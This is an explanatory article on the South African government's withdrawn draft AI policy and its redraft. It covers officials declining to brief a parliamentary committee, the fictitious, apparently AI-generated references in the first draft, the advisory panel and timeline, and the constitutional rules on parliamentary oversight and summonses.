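# South African officials decline to brief Parliament on the AI policy redraft

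## What happened in Parliament in November 2026

In November 2026, the officials rewriting South Africa's national AI policy appeared before the parliamentary committee that oversees their ministry and said they had no mandate, or authority, to brief its members. The committee was then considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, which would govern AI through binding duties. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) and Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026) both reported the exchange on the morning of 24 November.

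The ministry, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, is drafting the policy for the second time. It published the first draft for public comment on 10 April 2026. Solly Malatsi, the minister, withdrew it on 26 April because its reference list cited sources that do not exist. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

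The November meeting took place no later than the morning of 24 November, but the exact day and the names of the officials are uncertain. It is also unclear whose mandate the officials lacked, which affects how long the committee may have to wait. If Malatsi had simply not authorised a presentation, he could do so within a week. If the officials meant that nobody may discuss a draft until Cabinet has approved it for publication, the wait could last until March 2027, the deadline for the redraft to reach Cabinet.

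It is also unclear whether Malatsi attended. *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley* (Patel, 2026) reports that he had joined President Cyril Ramaphosa's delegation there about a week earlier, but that does not establish where he was when the committee met. It is uncertain how members replied, and whether they decided to call the minister, set a new date for the briefing, or take the proposal for an Act any further. The phrase "in the dark" is TechCentral's, not a finding by the committee.

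Officials had briefed the same committee on the first draft on 24 February 2026, a month before Cabinet approved it for comment. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed*, described a session meant to show members how the department was writing the policy. ITWeb reported that Malatsi came in person on 26 May, with a delegation from the department, to explain the withdrawal and what would follow it. The February session set a precedent for a briefing before Cabinet approval, but how far it applies depends on whether the committee wanted a similar progress report in November or the text of the redraft, which is unclear. Refusing to give a progress report is much harder to explain than refusing to hand over the text.

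The refusal also came at an awkward time. In May the department had told the committee that the redraft would reach Cabinet by November 2026, the month in which the officials appeared. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that by late October the Cabinet target had moved to March 2027 and the drafting team was working towards a deadline of 30 November. The officials therefore appeared shortly before their own deadline.

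### The minister, the committee and Cabinet

Malatsi, a minister from the Democratic Alliance (DA), answers to a committee chaired by Khusela Sangoni Diko of the African National Congress (ANC). The two parties are old rivals that now govern together. The ANC lost its parliamentary majority in the May 2024 election, and its leader, President Ramaphosa, brought the DA and several smaller parties into a coalition called the Government of National Unity.

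Party politics has been part of the affair since April. The ANC MPs' study group on communications called on Malatsi to appear before the committee "at the earliest available opportunity" and to identify the officials who had drafted and checked the document. Dean Macpherson, the public works minister and a DA colleague, defended Malatsi in public. But the November refusal may not have been one party stonewalling another. *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reported that Malatsi had himself asked in April for time before the committee once an internal investigation was over. It was officials who declined to brief the committee in November. The Cabinet that must approve the redraft also contains ministers from both parties, as did the Cabinet that let the first draft through.

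The committee's full name is the Portfolio Committee on Communications and Digital Technologies. Portfolio committees are groups of National Assembly members who question a ministry about its work and examine Bills in its field. Before the May briefing, Parliament announced that the committee viewed the policy's withdrawal "in a serious light". The committee wanted the department to explain the implications of the withdrawal, its plan to produce a credible policy, and "consequence management", the usual South African term for disciplining whoever was responsible. ITWeb reported that members questioned the department's remedies at the briefing.

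In a keynote speech on 29 July 2026, at a symposium held by the technology investors Naspers and Prosus, Sangoni Diko argued that countries should treat AI governance as a strategic advantage rather than a brake on innovation (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*). That position is compatible with an AI Act, but also with a good policy and active regulators, so the speech alone does not show which she favours.

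Cabinet, which consists of the president, the deputy president and the ministers, must approve a national policy before a minister can publish it for comment. The department's most senior official below the minister is its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, who in May called the episode of the fictitious references "highly regrettable", as Polity (2026) reported.

An unpaid panel of outside experts, which had seven members when the department announced it, advises Malatsi on the redraft, while the department's own team writes it. The panel's chair is Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Two days after the reports from Parliament, he predicted that "ridiculous numbers of jobs" would be lost to AI and conceded that the policy cannot yet fully address the problem (van Rooyen, 2026, *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*).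 On 4 December, TechCentral published *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026), a video interview of nearly an hour that covered the redraft. Rosman is an adviser, not an official, so a rule about what officials may tell MPs need not cover him. It is still odd that, within a fortnight, the public could hear about the redraft from the panel's chair when the team writing it had declined to brief the committee that oversees them.

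### How a policy differs from an Act

A policy sets out what the government wants to achieve and how it plans to do so. It can direct departments' work and show companies what to expect, but it does not by itself create an offence, a fine or a duty for anyone outside the state. An Act can create all three because Parliament has passed it.

South Africa has no Act on AI, but existing statutes apply to AI where their subject matter covers it. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in South Africa* gives the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 as an example. If a bank's AI system mishandles customers' personal data, that Act applies to the bank whether or not there is an AI policy. But if the system harms customers in a way that no current statute covers, someone would have to change the law to close the gap, and a policy, even with Cabinet's final approval, could only announce that the government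 intends to do so.

An AI policy and an AI Act need not conflict. In its 2024 policy framework, the department wrote that an AI policy would be the "foundational basis for creating AI regulations and potentially an AI Act", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *South Africa takes first steps towards AI regulation*. Under that plan, the policy comes first and an Act may follow. By February 2026 the government had decided to leave AI to the existing regulators of each sector instead of creating a single AI regulator, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). A committee that takes up an AI Act before the policy is finished is questioning that order, and perhaps the sector-based approach as well.

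The department usually drafts a policy and takes it to a cluster of ministers with related portfolios (for AI, the economic cluster), then to a committee of Cabinet. Cabinet next decides whether to release the draft to the public. If it agrees, the minister publishes the draft in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, and people have a fixed period to comment. The department revises the draft in response and returns it to Cabinet for final approval. Musgrave (2026), in *South Africa's draft AI policy headed to cabinet*, and Acts Online's *Draft National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Progresses to Economic Cluster* (2026) both set out the early stages as officials described them to the parliamentary committee in February. The first draft went from that briefing to the Gazette in about six weeks. Accounts differ on when the whole process would end, with Musgrave giving the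 2026/27 financial year and Mzekandaba giving 2027/28.

Cabinet therefore approves a policy twice, first for public comment and then in final form. The decision now due by March 2027 is only the first approval. In a statement carried by The Citizen in May, Malatsi promised "a credible AI policy outcome by the end of this financial year", which is 31 March 2027. If the redraft reaches Cabinet in March and the public again gets about 60 days to comment, final approval cannot come before May 2027.

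A draft at the comment stage does not commit the government to much. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the department calling the April version a "point of departure" and a "work-in-progress". Withdrawing it still took three steps. Malatsi announced the withdrawal in April, but Cabinet's approval became public only on 5 June, in SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The formal notice followed on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), two days after the original deadline for comments.

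Parliament does not vote on a policy at any stage, but it does vote on an Act. A minister usually introduces the Bill, though the Constitution also allows a committee or an individual member to do so. Parliament then invites public comment, both houses consider the Bill, and the president signs it into law. This process is slow. Malatsi tabled the Electronic Communications Bill on 20 April 2026, and in August Parliament was still taking submissions and had just extended the deadline (Patel, 2026, *Parliament extends deadline for public input on Electronic Communications Bill*). But MPs have the text of a Bill from the day it is introduced, whereas they depend on the department to tell them what is in a policy, at least until it is published in the Gazette.

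### Timeline

- August 2024: The department publishes the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024), a first step towards a national policy.
- 24 February 2026: Officials brief the committee on the draft policy before it goes to the economic cluster.
- 25 March 2026: Cabinet approves the draft for public comment, a decision that SAnews links to a further special sitting on 1 April.
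- 10 April 2026: The department publishes the draft in the Government Gazette's *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), with comments due by 10 June.
- 24 April 2026: The news site News24 reports that the draft cites fictitious references.
- 26 April 2026: Malatsi announces the withdrawal of the draft.
- 28 April 2026: Malatsi informs the committee and asks for time to explain.
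- 26 May 2026: Malatsi and his officials tell the committee that the redraft will reach Cabinet by November and open for comment in January 2027.
- 5 June 2026: Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the Presidency, announces that Cabinet has approved the withdrawal.
- 12 June 2026: A notice in the Government Gazette formally withdraws the draft.
- 21 September 2026: Malatsi now expects the new draft by March 2027, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*.
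- 29 October 2026: Van Rooyen reports the drafting team's deadline of 30 November.
- 31 October 2026: The redraft will stay unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment, reports Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*.
- 24 November 2026: The press reports that officials had no mandate to brief the committee, which is weighing a dedicated AI Act.
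- 26 November 2026: Rosman speaks publicly about job losses and the limits of the policy.
- 30 November 2026: The drafting team's deadline arrives. Whether the team met it is unclear.
- 1 December 2026: Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules in*, argues for using the rewrite to put rules into the policy from the outset.
- 4 December 2026: TechCentral publishes its interview with Rosman about the redraft.

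## How the first draft failed and how it is being rewritten

The withdrawn draft had gone through the department and Cabinet before anyone outside government noticed that some of the works in its reference list did not exist. Cabinet approved it for comment on 25 March 2026. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, who announces Cabinet's decisions, made the approval public on 2 April and said the policy would help the government regulate AI and adopt it responsibly, as SAnews' *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026) reported. On 9 April Malatsi signed the notice of publication, and Omega Shelembe signed the foreword as acting director-general. The Government Gazette published the draft the next day, with 86 pages and 67 numbered references.

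News24 first reported the problem in *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), after its reporters checked the draft's 67 references and could not find several of the works. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* dates the story to 25 April, but the web address of the News24 article contains the date 24 April. Moonstone also cites a report by the news site MyBroadband that an organisation called Article One wrote to Malatsi on 24 April about problems with the draft. It is unclear whether the letter mentioned the references.

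The department at first played the matter down, telling News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the draft's "substance, integrity or policy direction". But after internal enquiries confirmed News24's findings, Malatsi said on Sunday 26 April that the failure was "not a mere technical issue". He thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, SAnews reported.

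Ntshavheni announced Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal on 5 June and said it would allow a rework that sets national standards for the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews. Malatsi had signed the formal notice the day before. Under the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), the withdrawal took effect only on publication on 12 June, two days after the comment period had closed. The draft therefore formally stayed open for comment for its full term, although the minister had disowned it after 16 days. It is unclear what the department did with any comments it received.

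### The fictitious references

Most accounts repeat the number six, but it is a minimum. News24 wrote that at least six of the references were fictitious and that it could not establish the exact number. A month later, *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) said the department was investigating "as many as six", which treats the minimum as a maximum. "At least six" is the safer figure because News24 explained how it had checked the list, and the department gave MPs no count of its own to replace News24's. News24 printed five examples and did not identify the sixth.

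The six references are about 9% of the 67, but this understates the problem because many of the others were already in the department's own files. By a count of the entries in the gazetted draft, 28 are submissions that companies, public bodies and individuals had sent to the department about its 2024 policy framework. The six make up about 15% of the remaining 39, which a reader would have to look up elsewhere.

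Some of the false references name a journal that does not exist. Others name a real journal that never published the article, as Stuff also noted. Reference 5 cites a supposed article on regulating AI in South Africa by B. Babatunde and P. Mnguni in the *AI Policy Journal*, volume 2, issue 3, pages 143 to 156. News24 found no sign that the journal exists, and no article with that title in any major journal.

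Reference 9 is harder to spot because it cites a real journal, the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. It attributes "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability" to A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh, in volume 41, issue 2. The journal's managing editor, Dominic Griffiths, told News24 that it had published no such article and that nobody called Burman had ever written for it. Editors at *AI & Society* and the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* also could not find the articles that the draft attributed to those journals.

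Language models easily produce references like these because of how they write. A model such as the one behind ChatGPT builds text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of what is already there. Its training text contains a vast number of references, which follow a rigid form of surnames and initials, a year in brackets, a title, a journal, then the volume, issue and pages. If a drafter asks for a source on AI law in South Africa, the model may start with surnames that fit the region, add a recent year, and make up a title from the words of the request, with a colon in the middle because academic titles often have one. It is then likely to add a journal with "South African" in its name and a span of ten or fifteen pages. Each part is plausible given the parts before it, but unless the model also runs a search and uses the results, it doesn't check the finished reference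 against a catalogue of real publications. Such inventions are usually called hallucinations.

Language models tend to cite famous works correctly. The draft's reference list includes "Deep learning", a 2015 article in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, which so many people have cited that the most likely continuation of its first few words is the correct one. A model has far less training data on a narrow subject with a small literature, such as South African AI law, so it is more likely to blend pieces of several real references into a false one. Anné Verhoef, who directs the AI hub at North-West University, gave News24 a similar account, saying that the model predicts which sources would make a text look credible and scientific.

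The list had other warning signs. None of News24's five examples has a link or a DOI (a publisher's permanent code for an article), while nearly all of the computer science papers have at least one of these. Two more journal articles on AI ethics and accountability in South Africa also lack a link, but News24 published no finding about either, so they may be real. Reference 27 runs two works together, and the entry for a well-known textbook on deep learning gives two of its three authors by their first names. These last two are ordinary human errors, but they suggest that nobody proofread the list or looked up the works in it.

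The department first said that the false references had not damaged the policy itself, and that position has some merit. The draft drew on the 2024 framework, 32 submissions and consultations within government, and a proposal can be sound even if an article cited to support it does not exist. Malatsi told MPs in May that much of the draft's substance had met little opposition before News24's report.

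The false references were spread unevenly across the subject. The opening pages support their definitions of machine learning with real technical papers, but all five of the false references News24 gave as examples concern law, ethics, rights or justice, four of them in South Africa and one in Africa as a whole. A South African policy needs local evidence on those subjects more than on the definition of machine learning. It is unclear which proposals, if any, rested on the false references. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three of them for News24 and concluded that none existed. He expected doubts to spread to the whole document, which is reasonable when readers cannot tell which proposals had evidence behind them.

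### The hearing of 26 May

Malatsi spoke to the committee online while the internal investigation was still going on, earlier than he had proposed in April. He answered questions with Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, and Jeanette Morwane, an acting senior manager who presented the plan for the redraft.

The department had learned of the problem from the press. Malatsi said its own checks had raised no concerns before News24 published its report, and he acknowledged a "massive oversight", Polity reported. Shaik Imraan Subrathie, an ANC member of the committee, asked whether anyone had used AI to develop the policy and, if so, whether a person had supervised it. Malatsi replied that nobody had told the ministry about any use of AI or about references that still needed checking. He conceded that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", ITWeb reported.

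Jordan-Dyani said that ChatGPT was used at the editing stage. Two officials, by then suspended, had acknowledged using it to edit the document without saying so at the time. "Editing" could mean correcting the grammar of finished paragraphs, which should not add any references, or asking the model to expand a passage and supply sources for it. News24 had asked in April whether an AI tool drafted the body of the policy as well as its citations, and Jordan-Dyani's answer does not settle that.

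She traced the references to a document from Chile. Officials had translated it from Spanish and used it as background material, and she called it "the source at which the information emanates", according to Moonstone. Sangoni Diko, the committee's chair, asked whether the fictitious references had come into South Africa's policy from the Chilean document. Jordan-Dyani would not confirm that and said it was still under investigation.

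She was right to be cautious, because the explanation does not fit the examples well. Four of the five titles that News24 printed contain the words "South Africa", and a Chilean policy document is unlikely to cite four articles about South African AI law and ethics. A more natural explanation is that someone gave ChatGPT the translated text, or a passage based on it, and the model produced South African references for it. This is a guess, but it would fit both the Chilean document and the admission about ChatGPT, and the investigators could test it by comparing the two reference lists.

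Malatsi put much of the blame on the failure to disclose the use of AI. Adil Nchabeleng, an MP for the uMkhonto weSizwe party, had told the meeting that there was nothing wrong in principle with relying on AI and asked what guidelines the department had. Malatsi agreed about the principle but said officials must disclose when they use AI. Because some will not, he said, the department also needs its own systems, which it had lacked, for verifying what they submit.

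The missing checks matter more than the missing disclosure. Admitting to using ChatGPT doesn't make a false reference true, and anyone who looks the reference up will find the problem without knowing where it came from. Apart from the submissions in the department's own files, there were 39 works to look up. One person could perhaps have done that in an afternoon, and the draft spent longer than that at every stage on its way to Cabinet.

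ITWeb reported that committee members found the presentation too "brief" and thought it dwelt on remedies instead of explaining what had happened. They had a point, since the department did not fully explain on 26 May who had added the references or why nobody senior had caught them. Jordan-Dyani said she had to limit what she disclosed while disciplinary processes were under way, in fairness to the officials and to comply with labour law. That is a good reason to withhold names, but a weaker one for not explaining which checks the department had made on the draft, at what stage, and who was supposed to make them, because the department could have identified the officials by job title.

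The members also feared that the two suspended officials would become scapegoats. The draft had passed through several rounds of drafting, review and approval, and they asked how only two people could be responsible. Malatsi accepted much of this, telling them the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". Jordan-Dyani denied looking for scapegoats and said a precautionary suspension is not a finding of guilt.

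Malatsi's later remarks help the members' case. In September he said he had been "very, very robust" in his feedback to the department from the first draft onwards, Schutters reported. A few days later, Whitehead (2026) took the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* from Malatsi's explanation of how the references got through. So the ministry read the draft closely enough to argue with its contents, but nobody there checked the sources. Two officials may have put the false references in, but they were not responsible for the ministry's failure to check them.

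Someone asked whether the need for outside experts meant that the government lacked the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field. Malatsi acknowledged that it did not have that capability. "The truth of the matter is we don't," he said. He hoped his staff would pick up some of the experts' skills by working with them.

### The suspensions and the internal investigation

By the time of the committee hearing, the department had appointed an investigating officer and people to chair the disciplinary hearings, which it expected to begin within weeks. It had not publicly named the two officials. Jordan-Dyani said the investigation was nearly complete and the department intended to finish the process within 60 days, in line with public service rules, which would be 25 July if counted from the committee hearing. She promised to update the committee once the processes had concluded.

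On 15 June ITWeb reported that the investigation was still under way and the two officials were still suspended. It is unclear whether the investigation has since ended, whether either official has faced a sanction, or whether the committee received its update. Malatsi's remarks in September were about how the ministry had missed the references and did not give the investigation's outcome.

An outcome would matter to the two officials, and the people writing the redraft need one too. A proper finding would establish how many of the references were fictitious, whether ChatGPT wrote any of the text, and what part the Chilean document played. If a model wrote some of the policy's paragraphs, replacing the false references would leave those paragraphs in place.

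The department responded with rules requiring its own staff to disclose when they use AI, check what it produces and answer for the result. It is uncertain how far the rules had got by May. Moonstone reported that the department had begun to develop them, while Mzekandaba reported that they had gone through its internal governance structures and that it was enforcing them. Jordan-Dyani wanted more than self-reporting and said the department was also looking for ways to authenticate documents. It was working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance that other departments could use. She told MPs that the national AI policy had been meant to provide the overall framework for such rules, so its withdrawal left the department to write them without one.

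### Who does what in the redraft

Malatsi announced the advisory panel in his department's budget debate in May. Morwane clarified on 26 May that the panel only advises, the minister decides what to do with its recommendations, and the department's team writes the policy. ITWeb had reported at the time of the announcement that the panel's job was to "drive the development" of the policy, which suggested that the panel would write it.

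The panel has seven members. Moonstone, Mzekandaba and TechCentral all list Benjamin Rosman as chair and the same six people with him, and both Moonstone and Polity give the total as seven. In ITWeb's report of the hearing, MPs questioned the choice of "six members", a figure that leaves out the chair.

Rosman is an AI researcher whom *Time* magazine put on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in the field, according to TechCentral. The others are:

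- Vukosi Marivate, who directs an institute for data science and AI at the University of Pretoria
- Alison Gillwald, of the University of Cape Town and Research ICT Africa, a digital policy institute
- Heather Irvine, a lawyer who co-heads the technology sector at the firm Bowmans
- Tshepo Feela, a member of the National Planning Commission
- Jabu Mtsweni, who heads the information security centre at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body
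- Lufuno Tshikalange, an advocate

Committee members asked how Malatsi had chosen the panellists, what they would cost, and why he had not held a colloquium with many more participants. He answered that he had looked for a balance of academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity in a team of manageable size. The department pays only for items such as transport and venues. The panellists had to declare conflicts of interest.

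The seven are well placed to check a draft's evidence and its law. But none of their listed posts is in a trade union or consumer organisation, so people who may lose their jobs to AI have no obvious representative. A colloquium might have included such representatives, but it could not have gone through a policy line by line. The department responded that it would consult others separately before the redraft goes out for comment. It is unclear how much of that consultation has taken place.

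According to Mzekandaba, the panel is to judge whether the positions in the withdrawn draft are sound, backed by adequate evidence and consistent with good practice abroad, and to name the sections that need revising, expanding or removing. It also gives written answers to specific questions from the minister. It works from a "framing document" in which the department sets the government's priorities and the policy's direction. The panel can therefore tell Malatsi that a proposal is badly supported, but it does not choose that direction.

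One of the panel's tasks is to recommend real, published sources to replace the fictitious ones. That alone would be a poor way to repair the draft. If a drafter wrote a claim first and ChatGPT then invented an article to support it, finding a real article that agrees does not show that the claim is right. Somebody has to check what the literature as a whole supports, and change the policy if it doesn't support the claim. The terms allow for this by letting the panel recommend removing a section altogether, but it is unclear whether the panel has done so.

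The panel's last task gives it some leverage. It is to read the finished text and issue an opinion on whether the text accurately reflects its recommendations and whether any serious concerns remain. Malatsi does not have to follow the panel's advice, but if he departs from it, the seven experts can say so in writing before the redraft goes to Cabinet. The opinion would carry more weight if MPs and the public could read it, but it is also unclear whether the department will publish it.

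### The promised dates and the later ones

The department gave the committee a month-by-month plan in May, which The Citizen and Moonstone reported. By the end of October, the Cabinet stage was about four months behind schedule.

| Step | Plan in May 2026 | Position at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel reviews the withdrawn draft | July and August | Unclear |
| Department writes the redraft | August and September | Team working to a deadline of 30 November |
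| Panel gives its final opinion | October | Unclear |
| Cabinet decides on release for comment | November or December 2026 | By March 2027 |
| Public comment opens | January 2027 | Only after Cabinet's approval |

The original plan left little time even if nothing went wrong. Malatsi wanted a finished policy by 31 March 2027. If public comment had opened on 1 January and lasted 60 days, the same length as for the first draft, it would have closed at the beginning of March. The department would then have had about four weeks to read the comments, revise the policy and get it through Cabinet a second time. The first draft took 29 days to go from the committee briefing in February to Cabinet's approval, without any public comments to consider.

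The new dates became public in September. As late as 10 August, Daily Maverick (2026) still reported the old ones, under which the panel would present a revised draft to the minister by September and the minister would take it to Cabinet by November. (It also said the panel was producing the draft, which is the department's job.) The deadline Malatsi gave on 21 September for taking the draft to Cabinet was the one he had set in May for a finished policy, a much later step.

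The reasons for the delay are uncertain. In May Malatsi warned that the timetable depended on Cabinet's procedures and the rules for publishing drafts for comment. Neither would explain this delay, because both apply after the drafting is finished, and the drafting itself was running late. The plan was to finish drafting in September, two months before the deadline that van Rooyen reported.

A lack of capacity is a more likely cause. Malatsi had admitted that the government lacked the expertise, two officials who had worked on the first draft were on suspension, and the panellists were working unpaid alongside other jobs. After April the team also had good reason to be slow, since every reference now needs checking and a second false one would be far more damaging than the first. A two-month delay in the drafting would be reasonable if checking caused it.

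The 30 November deadline is an internal one for the team writing the redraft, so it was most likely for a complete text that the department can send onwards. The panel would then have to give its final opinion, and the cluster of ministers and a Cabinet committee would have to consider the text, between December and March. Even with the summer holidays, that is much longer than the 29 days the first draft took. If the team met its deadline, a Cabinet decision in March is realistic, and an earlier one is possible. March is still feasible if the team was a few weeks late, but not if it was two or three months late.

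### The Academy of Science's call for evidence and oversight

The first entry in the withdrawn draft's reference list is a submission on the 2024 framework by the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf). On 2 June, a week after the hearing, ASSAf (2026) called for stronger evidence, more transparency and better oversight in the government's work on AI. It treated the withdrawal as an opportunity to rebuild public trust, and welcomed what the government and its expert advisers were already doing. The academy's AI Steering Committee guided the statement, which left room for the academy to support the redraft.

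The department's plan goes a long way towards meeting the request on evidence and expert oversight, since the panel must check the sources and can object before the text leaves the department. The plan does less for transparency. Whitehead reported in October that the redraft would remain unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment, so the public cannot yet check the department's claim that the work is better this time. An August article in Daily Maverick argued that trust in the policy depends on the government being open with people about its procedures, and warned against asking for "blind trust".

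The good reasons for keeping an unfinished policy private apply less to its bibliography, because a list of sources reveals little about what Cabinet will decide. Before releasing the policy, the department could publish the references that the panel has verified, and anyone who doubted them could look them up, as News24 did in April.

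## Whether officials may decline to brief a parliamentary committee

An official with no authority to speak about a draft policy has a fair reason not to discuss it with a committee. The minister must still report to Parliament on that work, and nothing in the Constitution makes this duty wait for Cabinet. In November, the officials were probably entitled to decline a request for the text of the redraft, but the minister owed the committee an answer to any question about how the work was going.

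### The case for the officials

The officials cited their lack of a mandate and the position, reported by Whitehead in October, that the redraft stays unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment. It is uncertain whether they offered any other legal argument. The following is the best case a government lawyer could make for them.

Under section 85 of the Constitution, which appears in the Constitutional Court's *The president and national executive*, the president exercises executive authority together with the rest of the Cabinet, partly by "developing and implementing national policy". Until ministers have agreed on a policy, the government has only a drafting team's proposal and no position for an official to present.

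Disclosing such a proposal early could do some harm. The Citizen reported that the withdrawn draft would have created an AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people harmed by AI, similar to the state's Road Accident Fund. If the drafting team has dropped the fund and an official tells the committee, ministers who wanted to keep it would learn of its removal from the press before they had discussed it, and insurers would start lobbying. In a Cabinet of rival parties, that could make agreement harder.

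Information that officials give a parliamentary committee usually becomes public. Section 59 of the South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) requires committees to sit in public unless excluding people is reasonable and justifiable in an open and democratic society.

A lawyer could also argue that the committee was asking the wrong people. Section 92 makes members of the Cabinet accountable to Parliament "collectively and individually" for how they use their powers, but doesn't mention officials. An official who volunteers a view on unfinished policy speaks for a minister who may disagree, and has less legal protection than the minister would. Section 58 gives ministers and MPs freedom of speech in the Assembly's committees, and immunity from civil and criminal proceedings over what they say there, but it doesn't list officials either. The drafting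 team also had good reason to be careful because the department had already suspended two of their colleagues over the first draft.

The access-to-information law protects unfinished policy work too. Under section 12 of Acts Online's *Promotion of Access to Information Act, 2000* (2000), the Act does not apply to a record of "the Cabinet and its committees". But the redraft was apparently still with the drafting team in November, which would make it a departmental record, and section 44 covers those. In Acts Online's text of that section, a public body may refuse to release:

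- advice or recommendations that it obtained to help formulate a policy, which would include the advisory panel's written opinions
- a record whose release would disclose a planned policy too early and could reasonably be expected to frustrate its success
- a "preliminary, working or other draft" by an official

The department would not have to show that releasing a working draft would cause harm. The protection for drafts does not end after 20 years, as the protection for advice does. The original text in the Government Gazette (2000) is the same on both points.

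These provisions help the officials less than they seem to, because they cover requests for records, which an information officer decides. A committee that questions officials is using its own constitutional powers. Section 44 also allows a refusal but does not require one, so the department could release its draft without breaking the Act.

The Act's exclusion of Cabinet records does not make them secret. Malan, in the law journal *De Jure*, points out that section 32 of the Constitution, which contains a general right to information held by the state, governs access directly where the Act does not apply. In a 2011 case over the *Mail & Guardian* newspaper's request for a report on Zimbabwe's 2002 election, the Constitutional Court held that the state must give evidence that a record is exempt and cannot simply assert it.

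The access law is still good evidence of what Parliament thought reasonable, because MPs chose to let officials keep their drafts private. That supports withholding the text of the redraft, but it does not seem to justify withholding the date the team expects to finish.

### The case for the committee

The committee's best argument also relies on section 85. Under section 55(2), the National Assembly must have ways of holding the national executive to account and overseeing "the exercise of national executive authority". Under section 85, the Cabinet exercises that authority partly by developing policy, so the Assembly must oversee policy-making as well as its results. The Cabinet decides what the policy will be, but the committee can ask how the work is going and why it is late.

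Under section 56, the Assembly or any of its committees may summon any person to give evidence or produce documents, and may require any person or institution to report to it. The section has no exception for officials or for drafts on their way to Cabinet.

Section 56 of the Constitution lets the National Assembly's committees summon "any person" to give evidence, which plainly includes officials. If it left them out, the committees could not compel evidence from the people who run government departments. A defender of the officials might argue that the Constitution names officials where it means to include them, as in section 66(2), which lets the National Council of Provinces, Parliament's other house, require "an official in the national executive" to attend. That argument is weak given the breadth of "any person".

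The committee also had a practical need for a briefing. Section 55(1) lets the Assembly initiate and prepare legislation, other than Bills about taxing and spending. Members considering an AI Act needed some idea of the state of the redraft to judge whether it would cover the same ground and whether it would arrive soon enough to be worth waiting for.

The Constitutional Court has twice found that the Assembly failed in its duty of oversight. In March 2016 it held that the Assembly had passed an unlawful resolution that in effect excused President Jacob Zuma from repaying public money spent on his private home at Nkandla. The Public Protector, an independent watchdog, had directed him to repay part of the money. In December 2017 a majority of the judges held that the Assembly had again failed to hold Zuma to account, because it had no proper rules for removing a president and had never determined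 whether there were grounds to remove him.

Both rulings went against the Assembly itself. The committee therefore may not treat oversight as optional, and it would be wrong to accept "no mandate" as a final answer. But neither ruling obliges an official to answer a given question on a given day, and in 2016 the Court left the Assembly to choose its own methods of scrutiny. To force an answer, the committee has to use a summons.

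### How a summons works

The procedure is in the Government Gazette's *Powers, Privileges and Immunities of Parliament and Provincial Legislatures Act, 2004* (2004):

1. The committee passes a resolution to summon someone. The chair cannot do this alone.
2. The Speaker of the National Assembly agrees to it.
3. The Secretary to Parliament, who heads its administration, issues the summons on the chair's instructions. It must name the person, give the time and place, and state the subject of the enquiry and why the committee needs the evidence. If the committee wants a document, the summons must describe it.
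4. A sheriff, or someone the Secretary chooses, delivers the summons to the person, or to an adult at the person's home or workplace.
5. At the meeting, whoever is presiding may put the witness under oath or affirmation, ask questions and request documents. Parliament's own rules may limit the subjects and the kinds of document.

The committee might have been able to go straight to the last step. Under section 15 of the Act, the person presiding may swear in anyone present "who was or could have been summonsed", which would include officials who had come by invitation. The department could object that this power applies only to an enquiry in which the committee is examining witnesses, not to a routine briefing. The Act does not define an enquiry, so the point is open.

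A witness may refuse to answer on the same grounds as in the High Court, for example if the question concerns confidential legal advice. A witness must answer even if the answer is self-incriminating, but a court may not use it against the witness except in a trial for perjury or certain related offences. The government can also object in the High Court that disclosure would harm the public interest, and it might raise the same objection before a committee. The objection would be weak for a policy that the government means to publish within months.

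It is an offence to ignore a summons, refuse the oath, or fail to answer lawful questions "fully and satisfactorily". The penalty is a fine, up to 12 months in prison, or both. "Sufficient cause" is a defence for staying away or not answering, but the Act does not define it. The lack of a mandate would be a weak reason for staying away, since the summons itself requires the person to come, but a better one for refusing to describe the draft, especially if the minister had forbidden it in writing. A court would rule on whether the reason was sufficient only if prosecutors brought a charge.

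The officials almost certainly committed no offence by declining to brief the committee in November. The penalty for not answering applies to a witness under examination, and there is no sign that the committee had summoned the officials or put them under oath.

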